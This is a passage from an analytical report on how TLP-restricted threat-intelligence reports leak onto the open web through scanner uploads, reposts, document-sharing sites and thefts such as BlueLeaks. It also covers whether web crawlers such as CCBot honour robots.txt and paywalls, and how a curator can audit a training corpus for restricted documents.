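Outflank's decision to keep its tools private doesn't show how dangerous they are, because secrecy protected both the public and the company's business. Outflank says it made the decision well before the dispute over attack tools began, and it started selling the tools only later. But it was already using them in paid work for clients, and a tool that defenders haven't seen is more likely to get past them.

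The AMBER label on Silent Push's reports likewise doesn't show why the company restricts them. Attackers could learn from its hunting queries, but customers would also have less reason to pay if the queries were free. An outsider can't tell which queries the company would publish if it had nothing to sell.

Publishing can be good for business too. McGuire writes that customers can judge SpecterOps by its public work, so its openness doesn't prove that the techniques it publishes are harmless. He also says that many others in the industry keep their research to themselves for competitive advantage, so even a harmless technique may stay private.

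Microsoft's restrictions on MAPP are easier to interpret because Microsoft doesn't appear to gain sales by withholding proof-of-concept code from some partners, and those partners may protect its customers less well without the code. Danger to others is therefore a more convincing explanation.

### Reasons, lifetimes and help to an unskilled attacker

People who lack skill benefit most from details they can use without understanding them. McKee concedes that they can run public exploit code with few changes. A description of a technique leaves them more to do, although Fussell argues that a model can supply some of the missing steps. Many of the other details practitioners withhold would be useless to a beginner.

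In the table, only the lifetime for servers is based on a measurement, from the 2025 study of government network traffic. The other lifetimes are estimates based on how each kind of detail loses its value.

| Detail | Reason for withholding it | How long the reason lasts | Would publication help someone who lacks skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's name | Harm to privacy, reputation or business | Until the victim goes public, if it ever does | Hardly, unless it points them to an easy target |
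| Sources and access | Attackers would cut off the source | As long as the source, or another like it, works | No |
| Detection methods and hunting queries | Attackers would change what gives them away | Until they change it anyway, perhaps years | Very little; it mainly helps attackers who are already active |
| Live servers | Attackers would move to new ones | Weeks, perhaps months | No |
| Unpatched flaws and exploit code | Attackers could use them on anyone without the fix | Until owners have installed the fix, often long after its release | Yes, especially if the code is ready to run |
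| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Replacing the affected methods is slow | Years | Little from the mathematics alone; much more from a working program |
| Established techniques | Usually none, once the victim's details are gone | Does not apply | Somewhat, and more with a model's help |
| New techniques and attack tools | Defenders aren't ready for them, and exclusive tools are worth money | Until defenders can detect them; the commercial reason may last longer | Yes for a finished tool, less for a description |

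## How restricted reports end up on the open web

Every ISAC member that received Tarnbrook's AMBER report has the exact request that opens the gateway. Keeping the report off the open web depends on all of those members and on the companies that store their email and files. A copy can leak when a mail filter sends it to a malware scanner, a member reposts it or uploads it to a document-sharing site, someone stores it without a password, or someone steals it. Tarnbrook can also release the report on purpose.

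### Automatic uploads to a malware scanner

In March 2022 Germany's BSI warned that organisations were sending suspicious or quarantined email attachments to the file-checking service VirusTotal with little or no human involvement. Some were confidential, and according to ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads*, they included the BSI's own warnings, marked GREEN and AMBER, though ThreatDown doesn't say how many. Masterhacks' *Fuga de datos de VirusTotal expone los detalles de algunos clientes registrados* links to the BSI's warning, notice 2022-206270-1032.

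The organisations probably didn't mean to share anything. A warning about malware can contain the same web addresses and file names that a mail filter looks for, so the filter may quarantine it. A script then sends everything in quarantine to VirusTotal for another check. If a member of Tarnbrook's ISAC ran such a script, it could upload the AMBER report before any employee had read it.

VirusTotal's *How it works* and its *Privacy Policy* (2022) describe who can then see what:

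| Who | What they can get from an uploaded report |
|---|---|
| The public | The scan results, but not the file, which they can look up only by its hash |
| Antivirus companies whose scanners VirusTotal uses | The file, for internal security purposes only |
| Customers that VirusTotal has vetted | The file, under the same limit, and tools for searching the whole collection |

The customers include companies, governments and universities. According to VirusTotal's *What's new?* (2023), enterprise customers can also read the text strings that the service extracts from any user's upload. The free service doesn't offer downloads, but under the tiers that VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025, Lite, a paid level for small teams and new companies, does.

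The BSI's warnings were therefore available to a great many strangers but were not on the open web. A web crawler has no customer account, so it could not download them. It might collect the scan results, which often turn up in search engines according to ThreatDown's *Accidental VirusTotal upload is a valuable reminder to double check*, but those consist of verdicts and some metadata. This would be little comfort to Tarnbrook, because a dishonest customer could use the exact request against another company even if no language model ever saw it.

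The AMBER uploads clearly broke the label, because VirusTotal's customers are neither the recipient's staff nor its clients. The GREEN uploads are less clear, because vetted security professionals arguably belong to the very wide community that FIRST assumes by default. ThreatDown still counts a GREEN upload as a violation, and the BSI's terms support that view. BSI (2021) explained in a warning about the Emotet malware that recipients may pass GREEN information to partner organisations but may not publish it. An unknown VirusTotal customer is hardly a partner, and the recipients had agreed in writing to follow these terms.

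A file can leak from a collection even when access is restricted. On 29 June 2023, a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of its customers to the service. The Hacker News' *VirusTotal Data Leak* (2023) reported that the list contained 5,600 names, including those of people at the US National Security Agency. The upload triggered alerts for some customers, who had set up rules to search new files for their own web domains. VirusTotal removed the file within an hour and stressed in *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023) that no free or anonymous user could have downloaded it. But at least one user with access had already downloaded the list, and it reached the German magazine Der Spiegel, according to Help Net Security's *VirusTotal leaked data of 5,600 registered users*.

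Those alerts could also help an originator. The BSI could in principle set a rule that looks for its own name beside an AMBER label. Anyone else with the right account could set the same rule, including somebody who wanted to collect restricted reports.

Mistaken uploads were a known problem before the BSI's warning. In 2019 the Israeli security company Otorio said it had found thousands of files on VirusTotal from drug, car, food and industrial companies. Otorio's chief executive told Claims Journal that some were factory blueprints that could help someone plan an attack. Otorio sells security for industrial systems, so it stood to gain from raising the alarm, but VirusTotal agreed that users needed to understand the service better. Under VirusTotal's terms, users were already supposed to upload only what they wished to share publicly.

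VirusTotal also sells a private service, which keeps files within the customer's organisation and usually deletes them after 24 hours, according to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*. However, this service leaves out the antivirus verdicts, the results someone checking an attachment most wants. Hungary's national cyber defence institute (NBSZ NKI) recommends scanning files with antivirus software on one's own computer and using VirusTotal only for links. Its *Tájékoztató a VirusTotal biztonságos használatáról* (2023) classes the upload of a sensitive document as a security incident, because third parties can then read it.

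Other scanners have different defaults. According to ReversingLabs' *Privacy & Data Sharing*, the account type determines whether other customers can download an uploaded file, and accounts on the company's own appliances are private by default. Knowing that a member used a malware scanner is therefore not enough to tell who received the report.

### Reposted copies

Members also repost reports on ordinary websites, which they are often allowed to do. The Technical University of Darmstadt hosts the BSI's Emotet warning on its website, labelled WHITE. Frankfurt's Goethe University hosts a warning from BSI (2024), labelled CLEAR, about attackers who combined two flaws to run malicious code on Ivanti devices. The labels show that neither university needed to ask permission.

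*PSTA CyberBytes* (September 2025) is harder to judge. This bulletin comes from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, which the radio manufacturer Motorola Solutions runs and which shares threat intelligence with police, fire and emergency-call services. Every page has a GREEN label, and the appendix repeats the ban on sharing through public channels. Yet anybody can open the bulletin on a radio dealer's website.

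The bulletin doesn't show whether the dealer had permission for the posting. Motorola Solutions could have agreed to it in an email or a dealership contract, and TLP doesn't require an originator to change the label when allowing one recipient to share more widely.

Most of the bulletin's contents were already public. It has eight items: five on attacks against public bodies, one on trends in extortion and two on software flaws. All eight link to public sources, including local news stories, posts on the social network Bluesky and manufacturers' security notices. It includes no attackers' addresses or file hashes, which the alliance shares with full members through a separate portal.

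The alliance's analysts added comments on most of the items and a count of attacks on public-safety agencies. In one item, the alliance names a criminal group as the likely culprit in an attack on the state of Nevada, citing unnamed "trusted sources". At the time, the group had not claimed the attack, and other reports blamed someone else. An originator could reasonably want to keep that sentence among members, either to protect the sources or because it might be wrong.

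The rest seems to be labelled more strictly than its contents require. A summary of a local television story about a township's email server is hard to misuse and would probably qualify as CLEAR. The alliance may put GREEN on every issue out of habit, or because members expect something that outsiders don't get. It may also have labelled the whole bulletin to protect one sentence, although TLP lets an originator label passages separately.

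This bulletin shows that a GREEN label on a public page may cover very little private information, though one example can't show how common over-labelling is. If a curator ignored the label here, the corpus would gain almost nothing, since the news stories and security notices are already public, but it would take in the one sentence that came from private sources.

Over-labelling may also make breaches more likely. Someone who regularly receives press summaries marked GREEN has reason to treat the label as a formality, and may be careless with a GREEN report that lists servers investigators are still watching. This is a guess, and the dealer's motives are unknown.

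### Document-sharing sites and unprotected storage

Some websites let anyone upload documents that anyone else can search for. Cyjax, a British threat-intelligence company, looked at several in August 2025. *An exploration of information exposure on document sharing platforms* (2025) reports finding documents including non-disclosure agreements, internal procedures, training material, medical reports and files related to law enforcement. Many had notices restricting who should see them. Some documents described the layout of a company's internal systems, which could help an attacker find a way in.

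Cyjax also tested how quickly an upload becomes visible by creating an account on one site and uploading a file with the site's default setting, public. The file appeared in the site's search results after 30 minutes. It also appeared in Google, though Cyjax doesn't say how long that took. When Cyjax deleted the file, it disappeared from searches immediately.

Thirty minutes leaves an employee little time to notice the mistake. The file's quick disappearance from search results is more encouraging, but anyone who downloaded it in the meantime still has a copy, as does any web crawl that collected it.

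In several cases the uploader's username matched a current employee of the company that seemed to own the document. Cyjax thinks most of these people wanted to send a file to a colleague or keep a copy, and didn't realise it was public. A member of Tarnbrook's ISAC could expose the AMBER report in the same way while trying to send it to the night shift.

One of the sites uses AI to write a description of each upload. One publicly available upload contained only a notice that it was proprietary and confidential, and the AI described it as a document marked proprietary and confidential. A description of a longer report could put some of the report's contents on a separate web page without the original header.

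The study is better evidence that threat intelligence can reach the open web this way than of how often it does. Cyjax tested one file on one unnamed site and doesn't say how many documents it found. It mentions handling notices in general but not TLP. The company also sells a service that looks for exposed documents.

Storage that seems private can leak in much the same way. Cyjax describes a file host whose files Google had indexed, though users might have assumed that only people with the link could find a file because the site had no search function. The same thing happened at AnonFiles, which promised security and shut down in 2023. In another case, someone asked a public malware-analysis service to check a shared Google Drive folder. The service opened the folder and published contents that included job applicants' CVs and what may have been an internal presentation.

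One careless upload can expose a whole library of restricted documents if it contains both the link and the password. According to GBHackers, VDMA, a German engineering association, emailed a link to one of its portals together with the password, and the email became visible to VirusTotal's users. Anyone who found it there could have entered the portal.

### The BlueLeaks theft

In June 2020 the activist group Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets) published 269 gigabytes of American police files under the name BlueLeaks. The group said the files covered ten years and came from more than 200 police departments, fusion centres and other bodies. A fusion centre is a state-run office that shares law-enforcement and public-safety information among local, state and federal agencies and private companies. Its role in policing is roughly that of an ISAC in an industry.

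The Hill's *Potentially sensitive files from hundreds of police departments published by hackers* reported that hackers who said they were aligned with the Anonymous movement had supplied the files. The hackers seem to have stolen them from Netsential, a Houston web company. Police Magazine's *Hackers Steals Massive Trove of Police Files, Post Them Online* (2020) says the company ran portals through which police forces in several states shared data. The police forces could all have obeyed every label and still lost the documents, because they had entrusted them to the same supplier.

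DDoSecrets said the material included hundreds of thousands of documents, among them FBI reports, bulletins and guides. SC Magazine put the total at more than a million files, counting videos, audio recordings and other items. The National Fusion Center Association confirmed in an internal analysis that the material was genuine.

It is less clear how much of the release was threat intelligence. News coverage came weeks after the murder of George Floyd and focused on what the files showed about the policing of protests. The Hacker News (2020), for instance, highlighted alerts and guides about the Black Lives Matter demonstrations. These accounts establish that the release contained restricted bulletins, but they don't include counts of cyber alerts or TLP labels.

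There is some evidence that police agencies circulated labelled cyber bulletins. One from about 26 June 2020 was titled "Criminal Hackers Target US Law Enforcement Data" and marked U//FOUO ("unclassified, for official use only"), an older American handling label that a search for TLP colours would miss. The bulletin came out a week after the BlueLeaks release, so it is too late to be in the leak itself.

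DDoSecrets put the files on a searchable website, where people could read them without a police account. Any labels on the files stayed in place. A thief has no reason to remove a label, and a mark such as U//FOUO may even make a stolen document look more valuable. Someone who found one of these files years later, on a site that had copied it, would see an official bulletin marked as restricted, with nothing to show that it was stolen.

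Restricted information can also reach the web even when the document itself does not. A journalist obtained the association's internal analysis and described it in KrebsOnSecurity's *‘BlueLeaks’ Exposes Files from Hundreds of Police Departments*, which The Hill then cited. News stories present information from restricted reports as ordinary prose, usually without a label.

### Telling a breach from a lawful release

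A recipient breaches the label by sharing information more widely than the label and the originator allow. In a downgrade, the originator lowers the label, as MS-ISAC does with old indicators. Tarnbrook's agreement to the investigators' blog post had a similar effect. Either a breach or a downgrade can put the same paragraph on the same kind of website.

An originator who lowers a report's label should issue a new copy, because the old label is on every page. An AMBER header on a public copy is therefore some evidence that the label was not lowered. It is weaker evidence of a breach, since the originator may have allowed wider sharing without reissuing the report.

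Public-records laws provide another lawful route. In August 2020, North-Best used Florida's open-records law to request the U//FOUO bulletin about hackers (*BlueLeaks Bulletins (Florida Fusion Center)*, 2020). If an agency grants such a request, the requester may post a document that still has its restrictive mark. The release and posting are legal even though the originator hasn't downgraded the document and may have objected.

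A later reader usually has only the file and the address where it was found:

| What the reader finds | What may have happened | What the reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A CLEAR or WHITE label on any website | The originator released it, at once or after a downgrade | Reposting was allowed, unless someone changed the label |
| A GREEN or AMBER label on the originator's own website | The originator published it without updating the header, or posted it by accident | Probably meant for the public, especially if other pages on the site link to it |
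| A GREEN or AMBER label on someone else's website | A careless upload, a theft, private permission or a records request | That the originator once restricted it, but not whether this copy is lawful |
| No label | The originator never used one, or the copy lost it | Very little without knowing where the document came from |
| A news story about a restricted report | A journalist obtained the report or spoke to someone who had read it | That the story is public, but not that the originator released the report |

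CI-ISAC's sharing guidelines, which carry a GREEN label on the centre's public website, belong in the second row. The radio dealer's bulletin belongs in the third, as do BlueLeaks files that turn up on other sites. A reader can identify those files only by recognising the source or comparing them with the published collection.

Evidence outside the file can narrow the possibilities. If the originator's website has an identical document labelled CLEAR, the older copy's label no longer matters much. If the site has a shorter version, the missing passages are probably the ones the originator still wants to restrict. On a document-sharing site, a username that matches an employee of a member organisation suggests that the upload was accidental. The surest method is to ask the originator, who may also be glad to learn about the copy.

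## Whether web crawlers honour the restrictions

Suppose someone at a member company uploads Tarnbrook's AMBER report to a document-sharing site and leaves it public. A few automatic checks then determine whether a web crawl includes the report, and none of them uses the AMBER label.

### What a crawler checks before it keeps a page

Common Crawl publishes documentation for its crawler, CCBot. With the notes on its crawl releases, this gives roughly the following steps:

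1. CCBot takes an address from a list of candidates. It discovers addresses through links on other pages and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that some websites provide.
2. It reads the website's robots.txt, a file that states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. If the file excludes CCBot from that address, CCBot doesn't request the page.
3. It requests the page and reads the status code in the server's response. Code 200 means that the server has sent the page. Common Crawl stores other responses separately, and CCBot slows down if the server reports too many requests or an internal error.
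4. It doesn't log in. If the server wants a password, CCBot receives only a login form or a refusal.
5. It saves the file up to a limit of 5 MiB (about 5.2 million bytes) and discards the rest.

These checks cover the address, the server and the size of the file. The "TLP:AMBER" label is inside the document, and the documentation doesn't mention looking for it. The label is meant for human readers, and CCBot treats it as ordinary text, so a labelled report on an open server can enter the archive like any other file.

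CCBot may still miss the report, because Common Crawl takes only a sample of most websites. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, an average of about 51 pages per host. A document-sharing site may have millions of files, so a given month's crawl has a fair chance of missing any one of them. The longer the report stays online, the more crawls can collect it.

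### What a robots.txt rule can do

To keep CCBot out of a folder called "members", Tarnbrook's ISAC could add two lines to its robots.txt, one naming CCBot and one reading "Disallow: /members/". The standard for these files, RFC 9309, also covers what a crawler should do when it can't read them. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that an internal server error counts as a ban on the whole site, while a refusal, such as code 403 ("forbidden"), counts as no restrictions at all. If an ISAC's firewall refuses strangers access to robots.txt, the standard therefore treats the site as unrestricted, even if the file lists restrictions.

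A robots.txt rule also applies to a website rather than a document, so the ISAC's rule would cover its own server, but the uploaded copy would fall under the document-sharing site's rules. Handling labels stay on the copy, but crawlers don't act on them. The robots.txt file is also public, so an ISAC that lists a folder of restricted reports in it shows attackers where to look.

Obeying the file is voluntary. To find out how many crawlers do, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 40 days of traffic on 36 websites at their university, where 130 bots identified themselves by name. On one busy site they put up four versions of robots.txt in turn, each for two weeks:

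- The university's usual file, which allowed almost everything.
- A file that asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests.
- A file that limited most bots to one folder.
- A file that banned most bots from every page.

At the university's request, they exempted eight bots, including Google's and Bing's crawlers, from the last two files. They measured each bot's compliance with the waiting rule as the share of gaps between its requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, they used the share of requests that went to permitted addresses. Under the full ban, only robots.txt itself was permitted.

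| Type of bot | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one folder | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data scrapers, which collect training text | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI assistants, which fetch a page when a user asks | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary search engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| SEO crawlers, which analyse search rankings | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
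| Fetchers, such as those that make link previews | 92.7% | 27.7% | 37.7% |
| Intelligence gatherers | 80.9% | 37.2% | 9.4% |
| Headless browsers, which run without a screen | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 48.6% | 11.9% | 1.6% |

Across all crawler types, average compliance fell as the rules became stricter, from 61.8% to 31.4% to 26.1%. AI data scrapers, the type that matters most for a training corpus, instead complied best with the full ban. Their average was 77.1%, but companies differed widely. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to respect robots.txt, and their crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, obeyed the ban completely. ByteDance makes no such promise, and its Bytespider scored 2.8%.

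The figures come from one site, and the versions ran one after another, so other changes over those weeks could have affected them. The low result for search engines may be misleading. Four of the five search crawlers with individual results scored above 90% under the ban, and the average may include crawlers that the file exempted. Some requests probably came from impostors, because any program can use Googlebot's name. Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 bots, though mostly in very few requests.

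They give no results for CCBot, so a curator relies mainly on Common Crawl's own statement that the crawler obeys restrictions. A website's owner can at least tell the real CCBot from an impostor, because Common Crawl publishes the crawler's network addresses.

New rules can also take time to have an effect. On three of the university's other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week. If Tarnbrook's ISAC found that a folder of AMBER reports was open to crawlers, it would do better to take the folder offline than to add a rule.

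### How many websites set rules for AI crawlers

On 7 October 2026, Mehri and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of 600 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and got usable results for 569. Of these, 467 (82.1%) named no AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and 13 of those blocked CCBot. The researchers run a company that measures how visible websites are in AI answers, but they set their method before collecting the data.

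News publishers are much stricter. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site, up from 23% in September 2023. Some servers go further and refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers; 16.9% of the reputable sites refused two crawler names associated with Anthropic. A crawler that gave a false name would get past this kind of block.

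Neither study looked at security vendors or ISACs as a group. A vendor's blog is probably more like a start-up's website than a newspaper's, since the vendor publishes it to attract customers and benefits when an AI system mentions it. If so, robots.txt will exclude little of the free threat intelligence that vendors publish.

A curator also shouldn't take a missing rule as permission. Most of the start-ups had written nothing about AI crawlers, and the owner of a document-sharing site can't know which of its users' uploads are restricted.

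### Login walls and client-side paywalls

A login wall and a client-side paywall can look the same to a reader, but only the login wall keeps the text from CCBot. The server behind a login wall sends the text only to users who have signed in. With a client-side paywall, the server sends everyone the full text, and a script in the reader's browser hides it from people who haven't paid. CCBot doesn't run the script, so it receives the whole article.

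In a November 2025 Atlantic article quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, Alex Reisner examined Common Crawl's archives and estimated that they contain millions of articles from news organisations that charge readers, including The Economist, The New York Times and The Atlantic itself. Pixel Envy points out that publishers leave the full text accessible partly so that search engines can read it, and that they could build a stronger barrier.

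Common Crawl's director, Skrenta, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), writing that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, doesn't log in to websites and doesn't use "any method designed to evade access restrictions".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Reisner also says that CCBot doesn't log in, and Skrenta's reply doesn't address the scripts. They disagree about whether an article is "behind" a paywall if the server sends it to anyone who requests it. Technically, Skrenta has a good case, because CCBot does nothing special to get the text. But the publisher plainly didn't mean non-subscribers to read it, so a curator who wants to respect such limits can't assume that CCBot did.

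### Requests to remove material

The more serious dispute is over whether Common Crawl deleted articles when publishers asked it to. According to PPC Land's account of the investigation, The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles, and a spokesperson said that November that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner found many of the articles still in the archive. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that about half of its members' content had been removed. But according to the storage system's records, nobody had modified any of the content files since 2016.

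Skrenta explains that the archive files can't be changed, so Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. This account fits the dates Reisner found but is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's statement. PPC Land reports that Skrenta didn't explain where the percentages came from.

Hiding addresses also makes the search tool unreliable. Reisner found more than 1,000 domains for which the tool wrongly reported "no captures" in some crawls. At least one publisher had concluded from such a result that its articles had been removed. Skrenta says the tool was never meant to confirm removals.

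The publishers organised in 2026. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, sent Common Crawl a letter dated 29 April, according to PPC Land (2026). Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counted 20 publishers in the group that was opting out, among them CNN, NBC and USA Today. The alliance's own summary, News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, lists these main demands:

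- Common Crawl should remove a publisher's content from the archive on request.
- Its terms of use should prohibit using the archive for AI.
- Its opt-out registry, a public list of websites whose owners have objected, should warn users that unauthorised use of the listed content breaks those terms.

In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a lawyer's letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had already collected. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, quotes its argument that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. Publishers have made similar accusations against other companies. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that the newspapers had sued Brave, accusing it of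 bypassing paywalls and selling scraped articles to AI firms.

If CCBot had collected Tarnbrook's report, the company would face the same problem as the publishers. Common Crawl could keep the report's address out of future crawls and hide it from searches, but anyone who downloaded the old archive files would still get the exact request that opens the gateway. A developer building a corpus from those files could remove the report if someone told them it was there.

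### Which barrier protects an intelligence portal

The portals that carry restricted intelligence appear to use login walls. FS-ISAC's Share, Silent Push's AMBER reports and VirusTotal's uploaded files all require an account. These organisations also lack a newspaper's main reason for choosing a weaker barrier, which is to let search engines index its articles so that readers will find them. A vendor that vets its customers gains nothing if a search engine can read the full report.

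A sign-in prompt may just be a script covering text that the server has already sent. Portal owners can check in a few minutes by signing out, opening a report's address with scripts turned off, and searching the page's source code for a sentence from the middle of the report. If the sentence is there, a crawler can get it too. They should also try the direct address of any attached PDF, because some websites protect the page but leave the file open to anyone who has the link.

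If the portal passes both tests, CCBot can collect only what the server shows to visitors who haven't logged in, such as a title and a short description. Restricted reports then enter a crawl only as copies posted on other websites. The login wall therefore provides most of the protection that people might credit to the label, and crawlers have no equivalent check for copies posted outside it.

Barriers can also keep material out of a corpus when its originator wants everyone to read it. The PDF Association's *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available* lists logins and data-entry forms among the reasons crawlers can't reach many PDFs. Security vendors often ask for a name and an email address before they let a visitor download a free report. The report may carry no restriction, but a crawler can't fill in the form, so the corpus will lack the report unless somebody has linked directly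 to the file.

### Machine-readable preferences for AI use

Robots.txt was designed to control which pages a crawler fetches, and it has no standard way for a site's owner to state how those pages may be used afterwards. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, has proposed an addition called Content Signals. The owner adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for three uses: search, AI training, and AI input (giving the page to a model while it answers a question). For example, "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" allows a search engine to list the page but asks developers not to train on it.

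This would partly fill the gap that TLP leaves on training. An ISAC could use the line for pages that anyone may read but that it would rather keep out of training data. However, the line is only a request and doesn't change which pages crawlers may fetch. It also can't describe the sensitivity of a single document.

Google has a narrower version, Google-Extended, which a site's owner can name in robots.txt to limit some uses of the pages by Google's generative models without affecting what the search crawler collects. Apple has a similar one, Applebot-Extended. Each applies only to the company that offers it. According to Tobitt, Skrenta told a forum in June 2026 that Common Crawl was taking part in a working group on a shared standard.

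Mehri and colleagues found the Content Signals line on only 26 of the 569 start-up sites (4.6%), and they didn't examine whether any AI developer reads it. Anyone can check whether a particular ISAC, agency or vendor uses the line by adding "/robots.txt" to its home page address.

Curators can also check which restrictions a website had set at the time of a crawl, because Common Crawl releases the robots.txt files it collected alongside the pages. This matters because Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows only the rules that apply to it. If a vendor's robots.txt file banned OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and allowed all others, GPTBot would stay away, but OpenAI or anyone else could still download the same pages from Common Crawl's archive.

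### An accidental limit on long reports

The size limit keeps out some reports for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Common Crawl cut off every file at 1 MiB until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB. Web pages are rarely that large. Nagel and Vaughan, two of its engineers, reported that the change reduced the share of truncated HTML pages from 2.2% to 0.04%. PDFs are much larger because they contain images and fonts.

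In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) measured how much text the limit removes. Foppiano, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, used 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. Other researchers had downloaded complete versions of the truncated files.

| Limit | PDFs cut | Share of all the PDF text in those files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB, in force at the time | 23.1% | 63.1% |
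| 5 MiB, applied to the same files | 5.9% | 30.2% |

The second column is much higher because PDFs of more than 50 pages, which made up 5% of the collection, contained more than half of its words.

A cut PDF is usually useless, even if its first pages seem to be there, because the index that programs use to find each page is normally near the end of the file. Foppiano cut the large files at 1 MiB again and tried to read them with two common programs. One recovered 11.4% of their text and the other 1.4%. The better program opened nearly all of the files but got no text from 72.4% of them, so a developer who counted only successful openings would think that little was missing.

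A vendor's illustrated annual report, published for everyone, may well exceed the 5 MiB limit. A two-page AMBER alert, which is meant for restricted sharing, will be far below even the old limit, so CCBot would save it whole.

Developers can recover truncated files by downloading them again. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes building a corpus of about three trillion tokens from the PDFs in Common Crawl. The company tried to fetch 303 million incomplete files from their original websites and got 162 million, since many of the old links no longer worked. This gives originators a small, accidental advantage with large files. If Tarnbrook had persuaded the document-sharing site to delete a 10 MiB report before Hugging Face tried to fetch it, only an unreadable fragment would have remained in the archive, though a small report would already have been complete there.

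### Auditing a corpus for restricted documents

A curator can't tell from the crawler's checks how many restricted reports a corpus contains, so they have to search the corpus itself. FinePDFs would be a more sensible place to start than FineWeb, which was built from web pages, because ISACs and agencies often circulate labelled reports as PDFs.

Hugging Face removes boilerplate after extracting the text, which may also remove the labels, so the auditor should search the files as they were before that step. Common Crawl's public search tool isn't enough, because it searches web addresses rather than page text and may hide the domains of organisations that have objected.

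The search should allow for different spellings by matching "TLP" followed by a colour, in upper or lower case, with a colon, a hyphen, a space or nothing between them. It should include WHITE for old documents and AMBER+STRICT for new ones. A second list should cover other marks, such as the American U//FOUO, and the confidentiality notices of particular ISACs and vendors.

The auditor should exclude pages that explain the protocol. These pages mention several colours in their main text, while a labelled report usually has one colour at the top or bottom of every page, so a simple program can sort most hits. It will misclassify some reports that label each section separately, so the auditor should also read some of the rejected hits.

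**Judge a random selection of the rest.** Two people should judge each document independently, using the same categories:

| Judgement | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Not a labelled report | The page explains TLP, or quotes a label in passing |
| Released | The label is CLEAR or WHITE, or the originator has published the same text |
| Apparently restricted | The label is GREEN, AMBER or RED, the file came from someone else's website, and the originator has no public version |
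| Unclear | The originator no longer exists, or a records request or private permission could explain the copy |

The reviewers become unintended recipients of whatever they open. They should record the address, the label and their judgement without copying the contents, and should tell the originator about anything that looks like a leak.

A search for labels misses unmarked files, including those that FS-ISAC and CI-ISAC treat as AMBER, so the auditor also has to read a random sample of documents from the whole corpus.

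### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that the auditor reads 3,000 documents, drawn at random from a corpus of 13 million, and finds no restricted report. If a fraction *p* of the corpus is restricted, the chance of drawing none in *n* documents is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 documents this comes to about 0.1%, which is 13,000 documents in a corpus of 13 million. The corpus could contain an entire stolen archive of 10,000 bulletins, and the auditor would still have a fair chance of seeing none of them.

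The Wilson interval, which Mehri and colleagues use for their counts, gives a slightly higher bound of 0.13%, or about 16,600 documents. It is higher mainly because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. Either method is acceptable if the auditor states which one was used.

Ruling out smaller numbers of restricted reports requires reading many more documents. To show with the same confidence that the corpus contains fewer than 1,000 restricted reports, the auditor would have to read about 39,000 documents without finding one. To show that it contains fewer than 100, the auditor would have to read about 390,000.

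The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every restricted report they see. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to 26,000 documents. The auditor can estimate the share they recognise by mixing in documents whose status is already known and counting how many the reviewers get right. The auditor must also draw the documents individually. Reading 30 from each of 100 websites would be easier, but the formula wouldn't apply because leaked files tend to be concentrated on a few sites.

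Labelled reports are easier to count because the search has already narrowed the field. Suppose the search finds 4,000 possible reports, and reviewers judge 400 randomly chosen ones and find 20 that appear to be restricted. That is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the 4,000 probably include between 130 and 300 restricted reports. Reviewers could read all 4,000 and remove the restricted ones by hand. They would still have only the weak bound from the separate random sample for reports that never had a label or have since lost it.

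## How cybersecurity training corpora are assembled

Developers can keep restricted reports out of a corpus when they choose their sources and filters, before an auditor has to search for them. Most large developers publish little about these choices, but four teams that built models for security work have described theirs in detail. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) covers the corpus of the security company Trend Micro. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) covers Foundation-Sec-8B, a model from the network company Cisco. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes a university project, and *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from the company Dream.

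| Corpus | Sources | Main filters | Check on the right to share |
|---|---|---|---|
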